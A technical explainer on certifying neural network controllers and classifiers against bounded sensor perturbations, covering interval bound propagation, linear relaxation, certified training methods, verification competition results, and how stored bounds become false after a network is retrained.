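The cart-pole task is to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. The reward is the number of steps the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical, up to 200. Everett and colleagues ran a small DQN policy, with two layers of four neurons, from 200 random starting conditions. Its average reward was 200 with perfect observations, but fell to 105 under an attack of size 0.075 on every coordinate and to 145 under random noise of up to 0.5. CARRL with a box of radius 0.1 restored the reward under the attack to 200.

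The attack in these tests is designed for the ordinary DQN policy and looks for an observation that makes that policy take its worst action. An attack designed for CARRL might do more damage, so the 200 is a test result, not a guaranteed minimum.

In the collision-avoidance task, a vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for a collision. Only the measured position of the other agent is uncertain, so the box has zero width in every other coordinate. Each result averages 100 trials for each of five random seeds, with attacks of up to 0.23. Larger boxes led to fewer collisions, but the reward rose with the radius only up to about 0.1 and fell sharply above about 0.2. At a radius of 2.0, the vehicle moved away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even though its observations in that run were perfect.

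The paper gives two reasons for this excess of caution. First, the bounds get looser as the box grows. In one large box, the lowest value found for an action by dense sampling was 0.3, while the lower bound was 0.16. Second, very cautious actions take the vehicle to places that were rare in training, where its value estimates are less reliable.

For Pong, CARRL used no relaxation. The attacker could only move the ball down by up to a known number of pixels, so CARRL could undo each possible shift and run the network on each resulting image. The reward again peaked when the assumed error was close to the real one.

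CARRL is fast enough for control at these sizes. On one desktop processor, a cart-pole decision took 0.68 milliseconds with bounds and 0.24 without, and a collision-avoidance decision took 1.85 with bounds and 0.30 without.

### Why certified steps do not make a certified episode

For discrete actions, single-step certificates can guarantee a whole run in one case. If a deterministic policy completes a run, and the verifier certified at every step that the policy took the action it would have taken with perfect sensors, then the run matches an error-free run with the same random events in the environment. The first action is the same in both runs, so the next state is the same, so the second action is the same, and so on to the end.

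This argument fails at the first uncertified step. If sensor error changes the action there, the vehicle can reach a state that the error-free run never reaches. Certificates at later steps still hold, but they only guarantee that the policy acts as it would with perfect sensors in this new state, which may be a metre from a wall. A certified test run also gives no guarantee for runs with different starting states or random events.

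The guarantee is weaker for continuous actions, because even a certified action may deviate slightly. If each step adds a deviation of 0.01 and the system amplifies existing deviations by 10% per step, the total deviation can reach 11.6 after 50 steps.

To bound a whole episode, we can push the box through the loop repeatedly, from states to observations, through the policy to actions, and through the dynamics to the next states. But the bounds can become very loose, because a box doesn't record how the action depends on the state. Suppose the position s is between −1 and 1, the policy outputs −0.5s, and the dynamics add the action to the position. The true next position is 0.5s, so the system halves its distance from zero at every step. Interval arithmetic instead adds [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 0.5] to get [−1.5, 1.5]. After 10 steps the true position is within 0.001 of zero, but the box reaches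 almost 58 in each direction, as if the policy destabilised the system.

Better bounding methods and special training delay this growth. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train policies that a verifier can prove safe for the first K steps from any start in a given region. They represent the dynamics by a known ReLU network and use α,β-CROWN, which keeps linear relations that IBP drops. They begin training with one step, increase K gradually, and keep a buffer of starting regions that came close to failing. If the verifier still cannot prove safety for part of the starting region, they train a separate controller for that part. In each column, the table compares their method, VSRL, with the best of five other safe training methods.

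| Task | State variables | Steps proved safe, best other method | Steps proved safe, VSRL | Reward, best other method | Reward, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 8 | 80 | 383 | 214 |
| Vehicle among moving obstacles | 4 | 13 | 50 | 393 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 14 | 50 | 411 | 401 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 8 | 50 | 374 | 364 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 4 | 15 | 145 | 122 |

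Episodes last 500 steps, so the proofs cover between 3% and 16% of an episode. The only evidence for the remaining steps comes from tests, but it is strong. Wu and colleagues sampled 10 million starts per task and found no violation by their controllers over the full 500 steps. The proofs account for uncertainty about where the vehicle starts, but they assume exact observations and so don't cover sensor error at every step.

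Their lane-following results show that averages can mislead. For a policy produced by one of the other methods, the verifier could prove safety for 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, but for only seven steps from the whole region.

### CAROL: a lower bound on the return

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) bounds the lowest return, or total reward over an episode, that sensor errors can cause. A verifier can't propagate a box through a real environment or a simulator whose equations it doesn't have, so the paper's method, CAROL, trains a second neural network to predict the next state and reward, and propagates the box through that network.

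They illustrate the calculation with a policy that outputs its observation as its action. The state starts at 1, the next state is the state plus the action, and the reward at each step is the same sum. Each observation may be off by 0.5. (The full example also has random noise with mean zero, which drops out of the expected return.)

- In the first step the observation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does the action. The reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5.
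- In the second step the new error widens the observation to between 1 and 3. The action has the same range, so the reward lies between 2.5 and 5.5.

The return therefore lies between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without errors. These limits are exact because every quantity in the example increases with the ones before it. The limits are usually not exact when the loop includes neural networks.

CAROL adds an allowance for the model's prediction error at every step, repeats the calculation for N random starts, and averages the lower limits. Call this average R̂. The true expected return under the worst possible sensor errors is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

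> R̂ − √(V / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ) C

The first correction accounts for having only N samples, where V is the variance of the lower limits. The second accounts for predictions whose error exceeds the allowance, which happens with probability at most δ_E in one step. T is the number of steps. The constant C depends on how strongly the model, the reward and the policy amplify differences, and it can grow exponentially with T.

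These corrections are large at the experimental settings. Yang and colleagues used δ_E = 0.1, so the factor in front of C is 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20. With 25 starts and 90% confidence, the sampling correction is 0.63 standard deviations. They plot certified performance as R̂ per step, before either correction. They also estimate the model's error from recorded data, and that error rate is not guaranteed to hold in states an attacker steers the robot into.

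The CAROL experiments used four simulated robots, with IBP during training and the tighter CROWN for the final certificates. The policies were trained with ε = 0.075 or 0.05 but certified at ε = 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Even so, in episodes of 1,000 steps, the bounds were no longer useful at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant and at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. CAROL's policies still had better certified returns than policies from SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, two methods that train for robustness at single steps.

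CAROL's policies performed well under actual attacks at the full training radius. On Ant, CAROL's reward fell from 5,697 to 5,362, while that of the ordinary algorithm it builds on fell from 4,052 to 406. On Walker2d, however, CAROL's reward under attack was 3,774, below SA-PPO's 4,444. Certified training made each training step take about twice as long.

A CAROL certificate applies to a specific policy and environment model, so retraining either one requires a new certificate.

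### Sets that remember how quantities vary together

Replacing boxes with zonotopes can slow the growth of the sets. A zonotope is a centre plus a number of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. Quantities that share a factor vary together. In the position example, the position is β, where β lies between −1 and 1. The action is then −0.5β, and the sum of position and action is 0.5β, so the set shrinks as it should. Zonotopes capture the effect of affine layers exactly, but activation functions still require an approximation.

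Wendl, Koller and colleagues train continuous controllers this way in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026). Their method extends DDPG, which trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and another to estimate their value (the critic). At each step they pass the whole set of possible observations through the actor to get a set of actions, then pass the states and actions together through the critic. The critic's loss is the usual squared error at the centre of the output set plus a penalty on the logarithm of the set's width. A similar penalty on the action set trains the actor to give similar actions across the observation set.

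Smaller action sets also make the finished controller easier to verify in a closed loop. A separate tool encloses all the trajectories that the permitted errors can produce and checks that none enters an unsafe region. In a navigation task, some trajectories of a conventionally trained agent hit an obstacle, while the tool proved that the set-based agent avoids it. In their best case, Wendl and colleagues report successful verification for perturbations nine times larger than with standard training. The result holds across several verification tools, so the agents are less likely to suit only one tool's approximations.

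### Proving that trajectories converge

All of these methods follow the sets forward in time, so their proofs get harder with every step. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, instead check a contraction condition on a region of states. A closed loop is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially. The condition doesn't depend on elapsed time, so one proof covers any number of steps, provided the trajectories stay in the region.

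The method trains a controller network together with a second network that defines how to measure distance at each state. The condition requires that the symmetric part of a matrix built from both networks and the derivatives of the dynamics never has a positive eigenvalue. Bound propagation encloses every entry of the matrix in an interval. For a system with 10 state variables, trying every combination of interval endpoints would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a 1994 theorem shows that 2¹⁰, or 1,024, are enough.

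Whether the proof succeeds can depend on how the formula is written. In the paper's example with one state variable, two expressions for the same quantity produce different intervals. The usual expression gives −5.75 to 1.5, which proves nothing because the upper end is positive. The rearranged version gives −5 to 0 and passes. The usual expression gives a wider interval because it repeats some variables more often, and interval arithmetic treats each occurrence as independent, as it did with the position and the action above.

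They applied the method to a simulated quadrotor with 10 state variables and two small networks, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They used CROWN-style linear bounds because these gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. The certified region extends 10 units from the centre in each direction of space and 5 units in each velocity, with roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. Within this region, the learned distance to a reference trajectory shrinks at a rate of 0.1, which halves it about every seven time units. The ordinary distance can first grow by a factor of up to about seven, because the learned measure weights some directions more heavily than others.

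The certificate assumes that the controller knows the exact state, so it does not cover sensor error. Harapanahalli and colleagues also don't prove that the quadrotor stays in the region. In simulations from 100 random starts, some trajectories left it, and the proof did not apply to them while they were outside. The controller brought them back each time, and they converged to the reference.

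## Why interval bounds are loose and how training tightens them

For a network trained in the ordinary way, IBP usually returns ranges too wide to certify anything. Their width depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. Researchers now train networks specifically to make simple bounds work well.

### Lost dependence between neurons

Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when both depend on the same input, as in the earlier examples. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − (x − 0.1) is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.9 to 1.1.

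The same thing happens between the layers of a network. Suppose a layer turns inputs p and q into p + q and p − q, and the next layer does the same to those two values, giving 2p and 2q. If p and q can each move by r in either direction, each result can move by 2r. But IBP gives the sum and the difference a radius of 2r each, then adds these radii to get 4r. After ten such layers, the true radius is 32r and IBP's is 1,024r, even though the network has no activation functions.

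The true radius after two affine layers is |W₂W₁|r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁|r. The two are equal if no positive and negative terms cancel when the matrices are multiplied, for example if every weight is positive. More cancellation makes the IBP bound looser.

### Unstable ReLUs

A ReLU is stable over the input box if its pre-activation stays on one side of zero, so that it either always passes its input on unchanged or always returns zero. If every ReLU is stable, the whole network is one affine function over the box, and multiplying out the matrices gives exact bounds.

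An unstable ReLU has a bend inside the box, so no single affine function describes it. An exact verifier can treat the two sides of the bend as separate cases, but n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, and 2³⁰ is more than a billion.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input and gives up precision only at unstable ReLUs. The earlier two-action policy shows how it works. Its sensors read x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the score of action A is

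> A = 2(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(z), where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.4

The first hidden neuron is stable, so it appears here without its ReLU. The second is unstable, with z between −0.1 and 0.3, and Fast-Lin's upper line for that interval is 0.75(z + 0.1). Replacing the ReLU with this line gives

> A ≤ 2.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ − 0.975

The right-hand side is largest at x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.4, where it equals 1.55. IBP's upper limit was 1.7 and the true maximum is 1.5.

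For the lower limit, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU. A slope of 0 gives a lower limit of 0.6, a slope of 0.75 gives 0.675, and a slope of 1 gives 0.7, which is the true minimum. The best slope depends on the network and the property, so some verifiers search for it by gradient ascent.

The verifier can remove the remaining error in the upper limit by splitting the unstable ReLU into its two cases. When z is positive, A equals 3x₁ − x₂ − 1.4, which lies between 0.7 and 1.5. When z is negative, A equals 2x₁ − 2x₂. The minimum of this expression over the whole box is 0.6, but negative z requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.4, which raises the minimum to 0.8. Repeating such splits until the verifier can decide every case is called branch and bound.

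| Method | Range for score A |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.6 to 1.7 |
| Lines with slope 0.75 above and below | 0.675 to 1.55 |
| Same upper line, lower line with slope 1 | 0.7 to 1.55 |
| Splitting the unstable ReLU | 0.7 to 1.5 (exact) |

The upper line depends on −0.1 and 0.3. These are intermediate bounds, which a verifier needs for every hidden neuron before it can place its lines. IBP computes them exactly in this example because only one affine layer comes before the ReLU. Deeper in a network, IBP's bounds are usually too wide, which makes the lines looser. If the bounds on z were −0.5 and 0.7, the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU would grow from 0.075 to about 0.29. Intermediate bounds that are too narrow are more dangerous, because the upper line can then fall below the ReLU and make the final bound false.

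CROWN can compute the intermediate bounds with its own linear method, which is slower but tighter than IBP. A faster version, CROWN-IBP, computes the intermediate bounds with IBP and uses the linear method only for the final output.

### Training on worst-case scores

Certified training puts the bounds into the loss. For each training image, Gowal and colleagues build a list of worst-case scores, with the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limit for every other class. They then apply cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, to both the ordinary and the worst-case scores:

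> loss = κ × (loss on ordinary scores) + (1 − κ) × (loss on worst-case scores)

Cross-entropy rises as the margins of the correct class shrink, so the second term is at least as large as the loss at any point in the box.

With two classes, the cross-entropy for a margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). If A is the correct answer in the two-action example, the ordinary margin of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55. The lowest margin with a merged last layer is 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.64. With κ = ½, the combined loss is 0.60. Gradient descent can lower the second loss by making the network more robust or by changing the weights so that the IBP bounds become tighter.

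Gowal and colleagues had to introduce the worst-case term gradually. They start with ε = 0, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and slowly raise ε to its target while lowering κ from 1 to ½. The slow start is probably necessary because an untrained network has very wide bounds. At the full ε, the fastest way to narrow them may be to shrink all the weights, which leaves a network that gives nearly the same scores to every image. Shi and colleagues later shortened this phase by choosing starting weights that make the interval widths grow at a constant rate from layer to layer.

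The target training radius can also be larger than the radius used for certification. For handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues got their best result at ε = 0.1 from a network trained at ε = 0.2.

### The tightness test of 2018

Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on 13 points in a plane and compared IBP's output box with a dense sample of the true outputs. The box was very loose at first but moved closer to the true outputs during training.

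They also measured the effect on full-sized problems. For each network trained with IBP, they calculated the verified error rate twice, once with IBP alone and once with an exact solver. This rate is the share of test images for which the verifier can't prove that the network's classification is correct throughout the box. If the solver reached its time limit, they used a relaxation that needs less computation, and they counted any image still undecided as an error.

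| Images | ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |

At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the slow, exact solver proved only 16 more images robust out of 10,000 than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, it proved 590 more. On both datasets, the gap is widest at the smallest radius, where the loss does less to tighten the bounds. These results apply only to networks trained with IBP. For the ordinary and PGD-trained networks in the same study, even the exact solver proved nothing useful within its time limit.

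### Certified training in 2026

Training with tighter bounds than IBP's has generally worked worse than training with IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) cites two findings that help explain this. Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP, unlike training with the alternatives, tightens a network's interval bounds.

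Recent methods therefore keep IBP but soften it. SABR finds an adversarial example with PGD and propagates only a small box around it. MTL-IBP adds a weighted IBP loss to a PGD loss. The 2026 paper's method, AD-CERT, replaces the PGD loss with one that trains the network to imitate a PGD-trained "teacher". These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't make the certificates unsound, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

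The table compares AD-CERT with well-tuned plain IBP. Each cell lists accuracy on clean images followed by certified accuracy, the share of images that the verifier proves the network classifies correctly throughout the box.

| Images | ε | Plain IBP | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.5% / 56.0% | 79.2% / 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.5% / 35.3% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 26.8% / 19.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

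The new methods are much better at small radii, but at 8/255 they raise certified accuracy by only half a percentage point. The 2018 network had already reached 32.0% there. SortNet, whose architecture has no ReLUs, does better at this radius, with 40.4%.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* suggests that some of the reported progress came from uneven tuning. It compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, giving each 300 training runs per benchmark, to find the best certified accuracy at each level of clean accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the best results, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were ahead where clean accuracy mattered most. The paper also notes that researchers commonly tune on the test images. Tuning on separate images instead made every method's results worse.

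### Verification in 2026

The strongest verifiers use linear bounds rather than IBP for the final proof. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

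Two simpler entries show roughly how much the extra machinery adds. SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then CROWN without any splitting, produced 544 proofs. Agate, an early version of a tool that uses plain IBP and splits the input box into smaller ones, produced 254. Neither number fairly measures what simple bounds can do in ordinary use, because the designers of some problem sets removed every property that CROWN could prove easily, and Agate attempted fewer sets than the winner.

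Certified training and branch and bound depend on each other, and branch and bound is becoming a bottleneck. One of the 2026 problem sets comes from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a wider one had 60.3%. But the standard network timed out on 6.6% of images and the wider one on 14.3%, so the wider network may be robust on more images.

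Tight IBP bounds matter more for a controller that needs a certificate within milliseconds than they do in a contest, because the controller can't wait 1,000 seconds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* makes a similar argument for classifiers and recommends that future training methods aim for verification that takes little compute.

### From image labels to actions

Each image used to train a classifier has a correct label, but a policy usually has no list of correct actions. In one early solution, Fischer, Mirman and colleagues treated the actions of a trained DQN policy as labels and used a certified loss to train a second network to imitate them. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to extend this to continuous actions.

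Their own approach uses a model they call the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). At each true state s, an adversary chooses an observation ŝ from a permitted set, such as the box around s. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. For a fixed policy, they show how to compute the expected return against the strongest such adversary by repeatedly updating the value of each state.

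Finding the best policy is harder. In an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy is always optimal, but in an SA-MDP a randomized policy can beat every deterministic one, and sometimes no policy is best in every state. In the paper's three-state example, the adversary can show the policy one state in place of another. The policy that is optimal with perfect observations then gets no reward, while one that picks its actions at random still gets some.

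Zhang and colleagues therefore limit how much a policy can lose. Write π(·|s) for the policy's action probabilities at s. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. They prove that

> largest loss in value ≤ α × largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ)
>
> α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest absolute reward

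The maximum covers all states s and all permitted observations ŝ. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks.

In practice this limit is very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but no policy's value can change by more than 200 times the largest reward. The theorem is therefore useful only if the action probabilities change by less than about 1%. If they don't change at all, it correctly gives a loss of zero. Otherwise, it is mainly a reason to keep π(·|ŝ) close to π(·|s) during training.

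### Two training penalties for policies

The total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions. Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, because the total variation distance is never more than √(KL/2). For a PPO policy that draws continuous actions from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviations σᵢ, the KL divergence simplifies to

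> KL = ½ Σᵢ (Δᵢ/σᵢ)²

where Δᵢ is the shift in the mean of action coordinate i. The training penalty, or regulariser, is based on the largest value of this expression in the box around each visited state. IBP or a linear relaxation can bound every Δᵢ, and so bound the penalty from above.

The simplification loses little precision. For a single action, the simplified bound limits the change in any probability to 5 percentage points for a mean shift of 0.1σ and to 50 points for a shift of one σ, somewhat above the exact values given earlier.

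With action values, the corresponding quantity is M, the largest amount by which another action's value can exceed the chosen action's anywhere in the box. Training penalises an upper bound on M until the chosen action's value is higher by a small fixed margin. The penalty doesn't always make the bounds tight, since this training produced both the fully certified Pong policy described earlier and the RoadRunner policy with less than half of its actions certified.

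RADIAL, which CAROL's developers also used for comparison, penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. For action values, the penalty on a rival action is based on

> max(0, upper limit of the rival − lower limit of the chosen action + required gap)

Training multiplies this overlap by the chosen action's lead at the clean observation. The penalty is therefore small when two actions have nearly equal values, since confusing them would lose little reward. In the two-action example, the ranges overlap by 0.6, so the penalty pushes the network to narrow them even though B can never score higher than A.

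Training a policy on attacked observations is a simpler alternative, but its results have been uneven. Zhang and colleagues cite an early attempt on Pong that raised the score under attack only from −21 to −5, and they found the approach often made training unstable.

### The cost in accuracy

Training for tight bounds can make a network much less accurate on clean images. When Gowal and colleagues trained a network on downscaled ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, its error rate on clean images was 84.0% with IBP and 48.8% with standard training. With IBP, they could prove correct classification at ε = 1/255 for only about 6% of images.

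The accuracy lost to certified training has since fallen at small radii. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's teacher classified 88.7% of clean images correctly and 72.4% under a strong set of attacks. The certified network scored 79.2% and 68.4%, which is 9.5 and 4 points lower. Its certified accuracy was 65.1%, whereas the verifier failed on all of the first ten images it tried with the teacher. At 8/255, the certified network still lost almost 20 points on clean images.

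These numbers don't apply directly to policies. Zhang and colleagues report that their robust training noticeably improved reward in several environments even without an attacker. A policy can also work with less precise action values as long as it still ranks the actions correctly. But certified training may still reduce reward in a particular task, so the reward has to be measured again afterward.

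### What interval arithmetic can never prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that some loss of precision is unavoidable. Suppose a network should classify three points on a line, with a negative output at −2 and 2 and a positive output at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the natural goal is to certify every radius below 1 around each point. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can be robust at all these radii, but IBP cannot prove this for any ReLU network, whatever its size or shape.

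The proof is roughly as follows. The output must be positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is zero at both points. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network returns the same value at two such points, IBP's range for some slightly smaller interval between them contains that value. IBP's range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore includes zero, and IBP can't certify any box that contains that interval.

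They prove a stronger limit for networks with a single hidden layer. If ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, no such network lets IBP certify a radius of α around every point. For α = 0.1, the limit applies to 25 or more points.

The paper offers these results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it also discusses a good objection. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had already shown that any continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network whose IBP bounds are nearly exact, and *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* showed that two hidden layers are enough. Some network therefore lets IBP certify a radius of 0.99 around each of the three points. The impossibility appears only when the certified regions reach the boundary between classes.

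Policies rarely need that. Where two actions are equally good, a small sensor error may change the choice, and no method can certify it. If the policy keeps a reasonable distance from these boundaries between actions, the three-point theorem doesn't apply. But the approximation results don't guarantee that the network is small or that training will find it, so the practical gap may be due more to optimisation than to limits on what interval arithmetic can express.

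### Changes outside the box

A loss computed on a box rewards robustness only within that box. Brightening every pixel by 10/255 barely changes how the picture looks to a person, but moves it far outside a box with ε = 1/255. Korkmaz found that leading robust agents remain vulnerable to perturbations that don't depend on the policy. This finding is therefore compatible with the agents' certificates, but it undermines the idea that training against the worst case in a small box makes a policy robust in general. Such training can even leave a policy less robust to other changes than an ordinary policy.

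Enlarging the box to ε = 10/255 would cover the change in brightness, but it would also cover every other pattern of pixel changes of that size. Most of those patterns would never occur, and the wider bounds might be too loose to prove anything.

A better option is to describe the expected changes with a few numbers and draw the box around those. Ladner and colleagues include an example in which a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers placed an image-generating network in front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that control the visual surroundings. A box over these inputs covers changes that affect many pixels together. However, the certificate then depends on how realistic the generated images are, and the extra layers can make the bounds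 looser.

### Tightness depends on the weights

Two networks that compute the same function can have different interval bounds. In the two-action policy, the merged margin of A over B is h₁ − 0.2, with h₁ between 0.3 and 0.7, so IBP certifies A with a margin of at least 0.1. If we add a copy of the first hidden neuron, h₁′, and change the last layer so that the margin becomes 2h₁ − h₁′ − 0.2, the policy still chooses the same action for every observation, because h₁′ always equals h₁. But IBP treats the two neurons as independent, so it computes a lower limit of 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.2 = −0.3 and can no longer certify A.

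A tool called ReluSplitter does something similar on purpose to create hard problems for the competition. It rewrites a network to make stable neurons unstable without changing the network's function.

Training can make such changes too, because an ordinary loss depends only on the network's outputs, not on how tight its bounds are. The AD-CERT experiments trained networks with eight coefficients on the loss's IBP term, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As the coefficient fell, accuracy on clean images and under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then collapsed.

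Those were separate training runs, so they don't show how quickly a finished network loses its tight bounds when training continues. But if a certified policy keeps training on reward alone, the loss doesn't penalize updates that widen its bounds. After enough of these updates, IBP may fail to certify actions that it certified before, even where the policy is still robust.

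## How a cached bound becomes false

If further training loosens a policy's bounds, anyone who recomputes them will see certificates disappear. Without recomputing, the loss goes unnoticed, because a bound stored before the training stays the same even if the network now chooses a different action somewhere in the box.

Bounds are worth storing because branch and bound can take minutes for one observation, and the same observation may come up again in a fixed test set or a buffer of past experience. A cached bound is as good as a new one if nothing that went into the calculation has changed.

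### What a bound depends on

In *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, Wei and Liu (2021) describe a verification problem by an input set, a network and a set of acceptable outputs, all of which can change over time. One of their examples is a network that predicts where a car will go and adapts to the driver. They point out that verifying a network before deployment can't guarantee its safety if it keeps changing afterward. The definition of certification in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reflects this by requiring a computation "on the deployed model".

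For a policy, the dependencies are as follows.

| What the bound depends on | How it changes in practice |
|---|---|
| Weights and biases | Training continues, a developer fine-tunes or merges networks, or a program loads a different checkpoint |
| Architecture | A developer removes neurons, adds a layer or changes the activation function |
| Preprocessing | The observation normaliser updates its mean and standard deviation, or a developer changes units or clipping limits |
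| Layer modes | A program leaves dropout or batch normalisation in training mode |
| Adapters | A program loads, removes or rescales an add-on to the weights |
| Input set | A new reading arrives, or a noisier sensor needs a larger ε |
| Property | A developer adds an action or changes what an output means |

Number formats and the order of arithmetic operations also matter.

Developers routinely change a network's weights. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, list approximation, fine-tuning, repair and transfer to a new task as reasons to modify a deployed network. They note that existing complete verifiers had to start from scratch after even a slight change, so developers still relied mainly on test accuracy.

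A training run may save both its latest network and the one with the highest reward. If the verifier analysed the latest and the robot loads the other, the certificate doesn't cover the network in use. Some programs also keep the normaliser's statistics in a separate file, so the robot can load the right weights with the wrong statistics.

Dropout can invalidate a bound without changing any parameter. This training technique randomly sets some neurons to zero, and programs normally turn it off by switching the network to evaluation mode. Suppose the two-action policy had dropout on its hidden neurons and someone forgot to switch modes. Its margin of A over B is h₁ − 0.2, so whenever dropout set h₁ to zero, the margin would be −0.2 and the policy would choose B.

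Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using a mean and a standard deviation. In training mode it computes these from the current batch, so the output for one observation depends on the others in the batch. It also updates the running averages that evaluation mode uses. Running the network in training mode can therefore change its behaviour in evaluation mode, even if the optimiser never takes a step.

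An adapter is a small add-on that changes a network for a new task. A common type adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix. If a program keeps the adapter in a separate file, the policy changes but the original weight file does not. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) offers cryptographic proofs that an update has low rank, changes few weights or stays small overall. The paper cautions that these limits apply to the parameters, not the model's behavior.

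Merging usually means averaging the weights of two networks, and the averaged network can lack a certificate that both originals had. For example, the two-action policy and a copy with its two hidden neurons in the opposite order compute the same scores for every observation, so both have a certified margin of 0.1. Averaging their weights turns both hidden neurons into ReLU(x₁ − 0.7), and the margin inside the box becomes x₁ − 0.9. At x₁ = 0.9 the two actions tie, so the merged policy has no certificate.

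The input set and the property can change while the policy stays fixed. If the sensor error in the two-action example grew from 0.1 to 0.15, the lowest margin would fall from 0.1 to zero. If the developer added a third action, C, the bound on A's margin over B would still be true but would no longer prove that the policy chooses A.

### A change to one bias

In the simplest case, a cached bound becomes false when only one of the two-action policy's 12 parameters changes. For the observation (1.0, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, a program stores IBP's lower limit of 0.1 for A's margin. Further training then raises the bias in B's score from 0.20 to 0.35, so the margin becomes h₁ − 0.35. Since h₁ still lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the margin now ranges from −0.05 to 0.35.

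The stored limit is still 0.1, but the certificate is false. At (0.9, 0.6), the hidden values are 0.3 and 0.1, so B scores 0.75 and A scores only 0.70. A test at the received observation would miss this, because A scores 1.10 there and B scores 0.95.

Other changes to the same bias would have done less harm, or none.

| Bias of B | True lowest margin in the box | Stored limit of 0.1 | A wins everywhere? |
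|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | True but loose | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | Exact | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | False | Yes |
| 0.35 | −0.05 | False | No |

With a bias of 0.25, the cached margin is wrong but the action is still safe. The error may not affect a program that only checks whether the margin is positive, but it does affect one that converts the margin into a guaranteed action probability. The cache holds the same 0.1 in all four cases, so the only way to distinguish them is to check the current network.

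In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) tested how often verified properties still hold after ordinary retraining. Their certificates consist of a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, so they are cached bounds of this kind.

- They trained 42 aircraft collision-avoidance networks that provably never give a particular instruction in a particular range of situations. After retraining on data from a different range, 5 of the 42 had lost the property.
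- Two image classifiers learned five classes each and had 25 robustness certificates each. After they learned five more classes without the old training data, none of the 50 properties survived.
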